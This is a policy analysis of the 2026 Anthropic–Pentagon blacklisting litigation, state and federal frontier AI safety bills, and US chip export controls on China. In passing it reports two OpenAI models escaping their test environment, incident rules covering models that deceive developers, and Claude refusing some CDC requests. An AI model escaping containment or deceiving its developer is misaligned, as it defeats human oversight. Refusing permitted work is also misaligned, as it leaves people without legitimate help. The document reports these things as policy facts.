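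*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, explains how the majority applied section 4713 to this conduct. The majority read "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition requires a bad motive, so the majority could consider Anthropic's conduct without considering its reasons.

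The majority's main worry was that operations could fail because of what Katsas called "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority also found that the department had notified Anthropic promptly and given it a fair chance to contest the exclusion. On the First Amendment, it held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation.

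Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to stop "nefarious actors" who use deception. She said that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions the department considers unreasonable.

Suppose a company sells the army map software for 500 users, and the program locks out the 501st. Under the majority's definitions, the company arguably controls the product so as to decline to allow its use. The army could not use the law in every licence dispute, because it would still have to find that excluding the company was necessary for national security. But that finding would be almost the only protection left, and judges usually defer to officials on national security.

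### How far the rulings conflict

The different wording of the two laws can explain why one designation was legal and the other was not, but not why the judges interpreted the same events so differently.

In one incident, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The D.C. Circuit majority treated such refusals as evidence that Claude might fail the military. Lin pointed out that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Lin noted that the company had done nothing to stop the operation and that Amodei had told the department he had no objection. Anthropic has the stronger argument about what it did, but the department could still reasonably worry about the next disagreement.

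The rulings conflict even more sharply over retaliation. Lin was also judging Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which look much more like punishment than a narrow exclusion does. But she also found that Hegseth's designation under section 3252 was retaliatory, and he had signed it the same day as the designation the D.C. Circuit upheld.

The two courts also gave officials different amounts of deference. In April, the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military gets AI during an active conflict. Lin accepted that national security deserves deference, but said it was "not a blank check".

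On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements about the law point to different threats. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would grant a rehearing. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings favouring the executive branch, which is suggestive but a small sample.

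For now, Anthropic's victory in California protects its sales to civilian agencies and to contractors for work unrelated to the military. Its defeat in Washington keeps Claude out of the department's systems and out of contractors' work on them. But many contractors may not find it worthwhile to separate the two kinds of work. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, by lawyers at Blank Rome, advises contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. If many stop, the lawful exclusion could have much the same effect as Hegseth's unlawful order.

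### Who should decide what the military does with a model?

The department's best argument is about accountability, since voters can replace a president and Congress can restrict a military programme, but neither can replace a supplier's chief executive. If ten suppliers each had their own list of forbidden uses, commanders would also have to know which list applied to which part of a weapon system.

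A supplier's terms can also be unclear in combat. Suppose more small boats attack a ship than its crew can handle, so the captain lets the defence system fire without approving each shot. This might count as lethal autonomous warfare, but no captain would want to phone the supplier during the attack to check. Michael told the California court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either ban.

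Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, makes a more moderate version of this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise officials and decline their business, but he objects to a supplier staying in a critical military system while keeping control over lawful uses of it.

Anthropic's best argument is that a company need not sell a product for a job it considers unsafe. Its engineers know more than its customers do about how Claude fails, and a mistaken strike cannot be undone. "Lawful" is a weak standard where legislators have not caught up with the technology. For example, an agency may be allowed to read anyone's public posts because legislators assumed it would never have enough staff to read everyone's. With a capable model, it could legally compile a file on every adult in the country. The department's lawyers would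 also be the first to decide what was lawful, often in secret.

These positions are closer than the dispute suggests, because both allow the department to find another supplier and Anthropic to refuse the work. They differ mainly over what the department may do to a supplier that refuses.

One test of these measures is whether each fits the danger. If the department cannot rely on Claude in combat, removing it from combat systems makes sense. Stopping contractors from building it into those systems also makes some sense, although Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules already seem able to deal with risky subcontractors. But the danger does not explain why the federal housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a company that sells boots to the army could not use it for payroll.

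### What other developers accepted

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised the same concerns. OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Under Hegseth's January order, any developer signing a new AI contract would presumably have had to accept "any lawful use", unless the department made an exception.

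OpenAI's deal reportedly included a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to the press, but he was not an impartial judge, since OpenAI was a competitor that had just taken his company's place. A technical safeguard could in principle be stronger than Anthropic's contractual bans, because software can block uses that a contract can only prohibit. Its strength depends on what the software blocks and whether the department can switch it off.

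Employees of two competitors, OpenAI and Google, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, acting in their personal capacities. In the California case, 38 people working in AI warned that the government's actions would discourage experts from discussing how the technology could be misused.

### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

In June 2026, while both cases were pending, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which turned much of the department's position into general policy. Under it, no vendor may have the ability to block or alter an AI system that the military depends on. Agencies must terminate contracts that do not conform, though waivers of up to a year are available. The memorandum also calls for several suppliers and repeals the previous memorandum on the subject.

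Based on the evidence in the California case, Anthropic already could not block or alter the versions of Claude installed on military systems. The rule would therefore affect Anthropic's two bans mainly if a contractual right to object counts as an ability to block. The rule better fits a developer that runs a model on its own servers and can refuse requests as they arrive. That could include OpenAI if its safety layer works that way.

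This rule addresses the real danger that military software could stop working in a battle because a supplier has changed its mind. But a developer that can intervene can also fix a serious flaw or notice that a spy has stolen an officer's account. An agency that removes the developer's access will need its own staff for this work. Alternatively, the agency could let the developer propose changes but keep the final decision, as the department already did with new versions of Claude.

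A waiver gives an agency time to replace a model without a gap. It also gives the supplier a little bargaining power, because the agency still needs the model while it looks for another.

### What purchasing power can do

Anthropic's two bans were private restrictions, much narrower than a law. They covered two uses of one developer's models, and applied only to customers who had agreed to them. They were binding in theory, but Anthropic could not see whether the military complied. If Congress banned the same uses, the ban would cover every developer's models and would still apply if the military changed suppliers.

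The department could threaten Anthropic with much more than the loss of one contract. That contract, worth $200 million over two years, would bring in at most $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the full set of government measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", which is at least twenty times as much. More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about the designation, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because the court had blocked the measures in March.

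A small group of suppliers should give each one some power to resist, but only if the others resist too. Suppose each of *n* suppliers has a probability *p* of insisting on a particular limit, and each decides independently. The military cannot get an unrestricted model only if all of them insist:

probability that the limit holds = pⁿ

If each supplier independently has a 70% chance of keeping a limit on military use, the chance that all of them keep it is 34% with three suppliers and 17% with five. The memorandum's preference for several suppliers therefore weakens the limits that companies set, though there are good military reasons for it.

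Real suppliers do not decide independently. One company's refusal might encourage others, but seeing that company punished would presumably discourage them. Agreeing to refuse together would also expose suppliers to antitrust risk.

A supplier has more leverage if its model can do something that no competitor's can. In April, a month after Hegseth had called Anthropic a security risk, White House officials were discussing how to work with the company on Mythos, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. Lin took this as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage. It also shows that officials were willing to overlook a dispute with a supplier when they wanted its product enough. Their interest in Mythos did not restore Anthropic's two bans, however, and a lead of a few months over competitors would not protect those bans for long.

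Governments could use the same purchasing power to strengthen safety. The department already tests each new version of Claude with prompts that resemble real military tasks before approving it, although no AI safety law requires this. It could also make every supplier report dangerous failures as a condition of sale, and promise to tell suppliers about any failures it finds itself so that they can warn their civilian customers.

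## How has the fight over state AI laws changed what US safety rules cover?

Congress has never passed a safety law for frontier models, so limits broader than those in Anthropic's contract have come from state legislatures. The legislatures had to drop several duties from their first bills, and since 2025 the White House and much of the industry have also tried to stop states from regulating AI development at all. Most of those attempts have failed, and some of the dropped duties have come back.

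### From SB 1047 to the RAISE Act

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to take reasonable care to keep their largest models from causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, another Wiener bill, which mainly requires developers to publish their safety policies and report incidents.

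New York made a similar change within a single bill, the RAISE Act. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people, or of causing $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, after legislators agreed to replace most of it with wording based on SB 53.

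| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that spent over $100 million training a model, or over $10 million fine-tuning one | For the main duties, those with yearly revenue over $500 million | Those that spent over $100 million on training compute | Those with yearly revenue over $500 million |
| Outside audits | Yearly | None | None | None |
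| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | None | None | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Liability | State could sue for damages if a developer failed to take reasonable care | Nothing new | No private lawsuits, but a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Nothing new, and no release ban |

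All four versions use a threshold of 10^26 training operations. For a model that cost $100 million to train, SB 1047's maximum penalties would have been about the same as those in the original RAISE Act. The amended RAISE Act cut its maximum penalties to a tenth of the original amounts.

### What explains the cuts?

Companies got some of what they wanted from SB 1047 before the veto. In July 2024, Anthropic asked Wiener to drop the bill's proposed state agency for frontier models and the state's power to sue over poor precautions before any harm occurred. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked best, so the law should punish bad results instead of prescribing methods. Wiener removed the agency and narrowed the power to sue, and Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

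OpenAI still opposed the bill, arguing that it would drive engineers out of California and that the federal government should handle a matter with national-security implications. Several Democratic members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi, also wanted Newsom to veto it.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 regulated models by size and cost, although a small model could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. These objections cannot fully explain the veto, because SB 53, which he later signed, also has a compute threshold, and its revenue test excludes more developers from the main duties. Newsom also mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. That fits an explanation based on structural power, but it is weak evidence because any California governor would be likely to mention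 it.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030. Wiener removed this requirement in September 2025, and it is less clear who asked him to. Doubts among experts do not explain the removal well, because the panel Newsom appointed after the veto had favoured outside risk assessments.

Hochul said she amended the RAISE Act to give New York and California a common standard. That would explain nearly every change in the table, though not why New York kept its 72-hour deadline. Technology companies had also pressed Hochul to weaken the bill, and Trump had signed an order against state AI laws days before. It is hard to tell how much the companies' lobbying added, because the goal of a common standard would have been enough to produce most of the changes.

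The audits came back in the Illinois act.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reports that the bill's drafters exempted state laws with criminal penalties after talking to consumer groups. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried to remove the moratorium, but the House Rules Committee blocked the attempt. The bill's effects on taxes and spending got far more attention than the moratorium.

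If the House version of the moratorium had become law, California could not have enforced SB 53, and New York and Illinois would have had little reason to pass their own acts. Supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. But many Republicans also opposed the moratorium, including seventeen governors who asked Congress to drop it and Senator Marsha Blackburn, who wanted to protect a Tennessee law against AI imitations of musicians' voices.

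Blackburn negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with Ted Cruz, its main supporter in the Senate, but then withdrew from the deal. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The margin exaggerates how unpopular the moratorium was, because even Cruz voted for removal once the deal had collapsed. The vote was still a serious defeat for the industry, which lost even though the president's party controlled both chambers and the industry had a strong version of the race argument.

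Republican leaders tried again to pass a moratorium on state AI laws in November 2025, using the annual defence bill. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) describes how Trump promoted the idea by claiming that AI investment had made the US economy the "hottest" in the world. Trump also warned that China would catch up if states kept making their own rules. The moratorium on civilian AI laws had little to do with military spending. Its main connection to security was the bill itself, which Congress passes every year because the armed forces depend on it.

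Members of Congress objected to both the moratorium and a planned executive order in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Doris Matsui (2025). Republican leaders left the moratorium out of the defence bill in December. Their party was still divided over it, which explains the omission at least as well as pressure from outside groups does.

### The executive order and the Utah bill

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for federal broadband money left over after they had paid for new networks.

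The order could not cancel any state law by itself. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC has fought every federal attempt at preemption since that month. To win a case, the task force would have to persuade a judge that a state law violated the Constitution or conflicted with an existing federal law. Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so the task force would have to rely mostly on constitutional arguments. The threat to withhold money could affect a state sooner, because a governor might drop a bill rather than wait years for a ruling.

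MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) describes how the White House also put direct pressure on Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah. The Utah bill, HB 286 by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, resembled SB 53. It would have required developers with models trained with more than 10^26 operations and yearly revenue of at least $500 million to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It would also have required large chatbot providers to have a child-protection plan and given whistleblowers a right to sue.

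On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that every member of a House committee supported the bill, but it died in the Senate. White House pressure is the most likely explanation, given the unanimous committee vote and the letter to the majority leader, although many bills run out of time in Utah's 45-day annual session. This evidence does not show whether companies had asked for the letter. Voters apparently did not hold the bill against Fiefia, its sponsor, since they chose him over a sitting state senator in June by 69.5% to 30.5%.

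In March, the White House published recommendations for a federal law with a "minimally burdensome national standard". Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that even with all three branches of government involved, preemption would need support from both parties, which meant offering Democrats some federal safety rules in return.

### The June draft

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released such an offer on June 4. Their 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks and would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. It would also have protected whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

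Accounts differed on which state laws the draft would override. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not override the state frontier laws, while DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could displace those of California, New York and Illinois. According to Roll Call, Trahan's office said that those laws would be "federalized" and that California would also lose a law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. The sponsor's account is the best guide to what the draft was meant to do.

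Safety groups disliked the exchange. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn a floor for AI rules into a federal ceiling. On June 16, 203 state lawmakers, including Fiefia, from 42 states warned that technology companies would "almost certainly weaponize" the clause in court. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that a leading House Democrat also undercut the draft. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House, by contrast, was sceptical of any strict requirements on companies.

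### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23. It would require yearly audits similar to those in Illinois, but a new Commerce Department official would also set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, so a developer could not pass an audit by promising very little.

The largest developers would also need a licensed assessor, which the bill calls an independent verification organization. At least every six months, the assessor would report to the developer and the government at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to describe what it will fix, and the assessor would have another seven days to decide whether that is sufficient.

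The assessor must accept a developer's precautions if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is so loose that a developer who expected a model to cure several cancers could use it to justify a considerable chance of disaster. Assessors who approved a dangerous model by mistake would be immune from lawsuits unless they committed wilful misconduct, although officials could revoke their licences.

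Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 if it put lives in imminent danger. Incidents include theft of a model's weights, loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. OpenAI would have had to report the escape of two models from its test environment in July, if they were frontier models. Large developers would also send the government a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. All these reports would be confidential, and Congress would get only anonymised totals once a year.

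The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation, so a developer that filed a report 30 days late could owe $30 million. Both the U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general could sue.

The bill also brings back something like SB 1047's shutdown duty, but gives the decision to the government. If the secretary of commerce found that a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals possible. A developer that ignored an order could owe $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke it could go to prison for up to ten years.

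This would be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It could therefore limit the kind of power the Commerce Department used in June, when export controls took two Anthropic models offline. Under the bill, officials would have to give written reasons for a final order, and the developer could ask for a hearing. Officials could presumably still use export controls for other reasons, such as keeping a model from foreign spies.

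### From a ceiling to a floor

In return for these duties, the July bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI, and enforce general laws such as those on negligence. California could probably keep its law on training data, because that law isn't about catastrophic risk. The three areas don't include whistleblower protection, which the bill no longer contained.

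The ban on state rules was narrower than in the June draft, but it had no end date. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act as the ban's targets. The ban's own wording is less clear, because a state could argue that obligations already in force are not "new".

The ban would also have covered more developers than the federal duties. It applied to anyone who builds an AI model, while the duties applied only to developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. A developer that trained a dangerous model with slightly less compute would have had no federal duties, and no state could have required it to report an incident involving catastrophic risk.

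On November 19, Trahan published an outline that would replace the July bill's preemption with floor preemption, under which stricter state laws would survive. Suppose a developer has trained a model above the threshold and has annual revenue of $600 million, but has spent only $900 million on AI development over three years. Illinois requires such a developer to undergo an audit from 2028, but it would not meet the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion spending test. Illinois could still make it hire an auditor under a federal floor, whereas nobody could under the July bill.

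Trahan has not released the full text, so it is unclear how courts would decide whether a state law is stricter. For example, a state might require faster incident reports than the federal law but cover fewer kinds of incident. Companies would also lose much of what they wanted from preemption, since they would still have to follow the strictest state's rules.

Safety groups had been asking for this kind of change since June, when Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state. Their criticism may have helped narrow the bill in July. But the move to a floor came only 16 days after Democrats won control of Congress. This timing suggests that the election mattered more, because it meant Trahan no longer needed to offer Republicans as much.

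### One national standard or fifty?

The case for a single standard rests partly on compliance costs. A co-sponsor of the June draft argued that separate state laws would make it harder for American companies to compete and do little for consumers, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte). The best-known estimate is from Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the trade association CCIA, who estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

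About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue. Wagener assumes that without state AI laws, businesses would adopt AI faster, become more productive and pay more tax. The federal government collects roughly 17% of the country's economic output in taxes, so the estimate requires about $3.3 trillion of additional output, a little under 1% of what the United States will probably produce in those ten years.

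An effect this large is possible if states seriously discourage businesses from using AI, but the estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity, and CCIA's members would benefit from preemption. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, of which Wagener counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone. Very few of those deal with catastrophic risk, so the estimate is of little use for judging the FRONTIER Act, which would leave most of the others in place.

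The cost of complying with several states' laws looks small for frontier developers. Even if California, New York and Illinois each made Anthropic pay for a separate testing programme as expensive as Alexander's, the total would be about 0.2% of its yearly spending on compute and infrastructure. The real cost would be lower, because one set of tests can satisfy all three states.

Legal conflict is a better argument in principle, since a company cannot obey two laws that require opposite things. But the frontier laws mostly differ in how much they require. A developer that reports an incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. In May 2026, CCIA warned of a "fragmented regulatory environment" when it asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto SB 5, a broad AI law, but he signed it. Small companies that sell AI tools for hiring or customer service in many states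 have more reason to worry about such laws, but the FRONTIER Act would leave most of those laws in place.

Competition with China does not help much in choosing between state and federal rules, because an audit takes the same time whichever government requires it. Competition is a reason to prefer a federal law only if that law saves duplicated work or is weaker than the state laws. If it is weaker, its supporters should defend the weaker protection directly.

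The best argument for state laws is that states have acted while Congress has not. State laws have also given Congress provisions to copy. The FRONTIER Act shares its audit rules, its 72-hour deadline and much of its definition of catastrophic risk with the Illinois act. If the 2025 moratorium had passed, Congress would have had much less experience to draw on.

However, states do some jobs badly. They have few specialists who can test a frontier model and no general right to see classified evidence about what it can do. A state also cannot easily stop a dangerous model that runs on servers outside its borders. These are good reasons for federal testing and emergency powers, but Congress can create both without banning stricter state audits.

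### After the November elections

Democrats won the House and the Senate on November 3, 2026. By the next morning they had taken at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the old Congress ends in early January, so its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

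Democrats plan to go further than the July bill in some respects. According to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), Trahan wants independent experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards, and a law to clarify that companies can be responsible for harm their AI systems cause. Liability was one of the first things state legislators gave up. Committee chairs will also be able to make company executives testify under oath.

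Technology shares fell sharply two days after the election, partly because investors feared that Congress would slow AI development. If such falls continued, structural power might lead legislators to retreat from safety rules. But Revell (2026) reported in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that analysts expected AI investment to stay strong in 2027. Legislators therefore have little reason yet to think that safety rules would end the boom.

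The most drastic proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would outlaw both AI far more capable than humans and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in November that the ban would criminalize existing AI.

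Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, is a priority for the new Congress. This ban would be easier to defend than a pause on all advanced development, but legislators would have to decide how much an AI system may contribute to building its successor. Anthropic could hardly comply with a strict limit, because Claude already writes most of the company's code.

Any of these bills would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, wrote the day after the election that Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. They would then need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted, so Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the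 House.

Commentators disagree about how this will affect the bills. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) argues that the threat of a veto gives Democrats a reason to write light rules that Trump could accept. Hashim expects Congress in early 2027 to pass a bill that is stronger than the FRONTIER Act and requires the most powerful models to be tested and approved. He thinks Trump might sign it, because companies are softening their opposition and Trump may blame his advisers for the defeat.

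Trump has repeatedly rejected mandatory AI rules, so Hashim's forecast looks optimistic. Democrats could also attach AI rules to a bill Congress has to pass every year, as Republicans tried with preemption in 2025. That would force Trump to choose between accepting the rules and holding up something he wants, such as military spending. If neither approach works, the state laws will remain in force, and legislatures can keep adding to them.

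## What happens when chip sellers' profits conflict with security policy?

The White House and much of the industry cited competition with China to argue for fewer rules in the fight over state AI laws, but the same competition is an argument for strict rules on chip exports. The US government has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Nvidia, which supplies more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, has argued for looser limits.

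### How the controls work

A company that wants to sell an advanced AI chip to a Chinese customer needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. BIS uses performance limits to decide which chips count as advanced. Its first rule, from October 2022, covered chips that combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips, as Gupta and Reddie explain in *The LLM Mirage* (2026). Nvidia then sold China versions with slower connections. In October 2023, BIS dropped the connection test and relied mainly on a score:

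score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, and it scores only about 2,400. But the H20 has fast memory, which often matters more than processing speed when running a trained model. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* reports that officials came to see it as the last hardware chokepoint for Chinese AI.

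Export restrictions also depend on the buyer. US exporters generally need a licence to sell even ordinary products to a company on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The Pentagon's separate list of alleged Chinese military companies does not automatically block chip sales.

BIS relies heavily on sellers to notice suspicious customers. A smuggler could order servers for a data centre in Singapore and send some on to China. Chinese developers can also use chips in other countries over the internet, so no hardware crosses the border. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cites reports of this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

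### From the diffusion rule to the H200

The Biden administration tried to make such evasion harder with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Besides restricting exports of some model weights, the rule sorted countries into three groups. Trusted allies could buy chips easily, countries of concern were denied them, and the rest could buy up to a quota. The quotas would have left smugglers fewer chips to divert, but they would also have limited honest customers. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, calling it burdensome for industry and damaging to diplomatic relations.

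The Trump administration tightened controls on China in April 2025 by halting sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, then reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. That August, Nvidia and its smaller American competitor AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from such chip sales to China.

The next change was much bigger because it covered Nvidia's H200, which is as fast as the H100 and has more memory. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that Trump discussed chips with Xi Jinping in South Korea in October 2025. In December, Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States, a payment he called a tariff. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

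In January 2026, BIS began to review applications for such chips case by case instead of rejecting nearly all of them. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), sellers had to show that exports would not reduce the supply available to American customers, that the Chinese buyers had screening procedures, and that the chips had passed independent tests in the United States.

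BIS normally keeps licence applications confidential, but in November the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a legal power to publish some. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) says companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and BIS approved more than 879,000. Some of the buyers were on the Pentagon's list of alleged military-backed companies, as CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) also reports. Nvidia got approval to sell 75,000 chips to each of Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

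If every approved chip were as fast as an H200, together they would equal about 880,000 H100s, or about three quarters of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic used in December 2025. But the BIS tables, dated May 11, mark the sales as "Approved, not shipped", and the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that H200 exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

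China was also restricting these imports. Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) reported in July that Beijing was preparing to allow limited purchases to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency. The first H200s had reached ByteDance and Tencent by August, but the companies had to keep most of their allowance outside mainland China, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

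Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products to China in its third quarter, then stopped shipping them. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number BIS had approved. A 25% payment on those sales would be $600 million.

### Smuggling and the Senate hearing

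For years Nvidia denied that its most advanced chips were reaching China illegally. On December 3, 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." His admission confirms that smuggling happens, but not how much of it there is. It is more convincing than the earlier denials because it hurts Nvidia's case.

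The hearing followed Jensen Huang's brief resignation in November over personal conduct, including a relationship with Alice Huang, who had worked for Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that US officials say she had contact with a Chinese spy agency. He testified that he did not believe she was a spy and that he never gave her confidential information.

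Huang said he learned in 2024 that the government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later found out that Megaspeed did not want it to examine some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

In the written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that to his knowledge Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them. This may be true, but belief is a weak standard for a seller. A company that asks its customers few questions will rarely suspect them, and each extra question could lose it a sale.

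Congress could make enforcement depend less on what sellers choose to ask. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where advanced chips are, such as inspections, company statements, or signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible*, 2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. In his statement, Huang says Nvidia has already deployed technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, which gives Foster's account some support.

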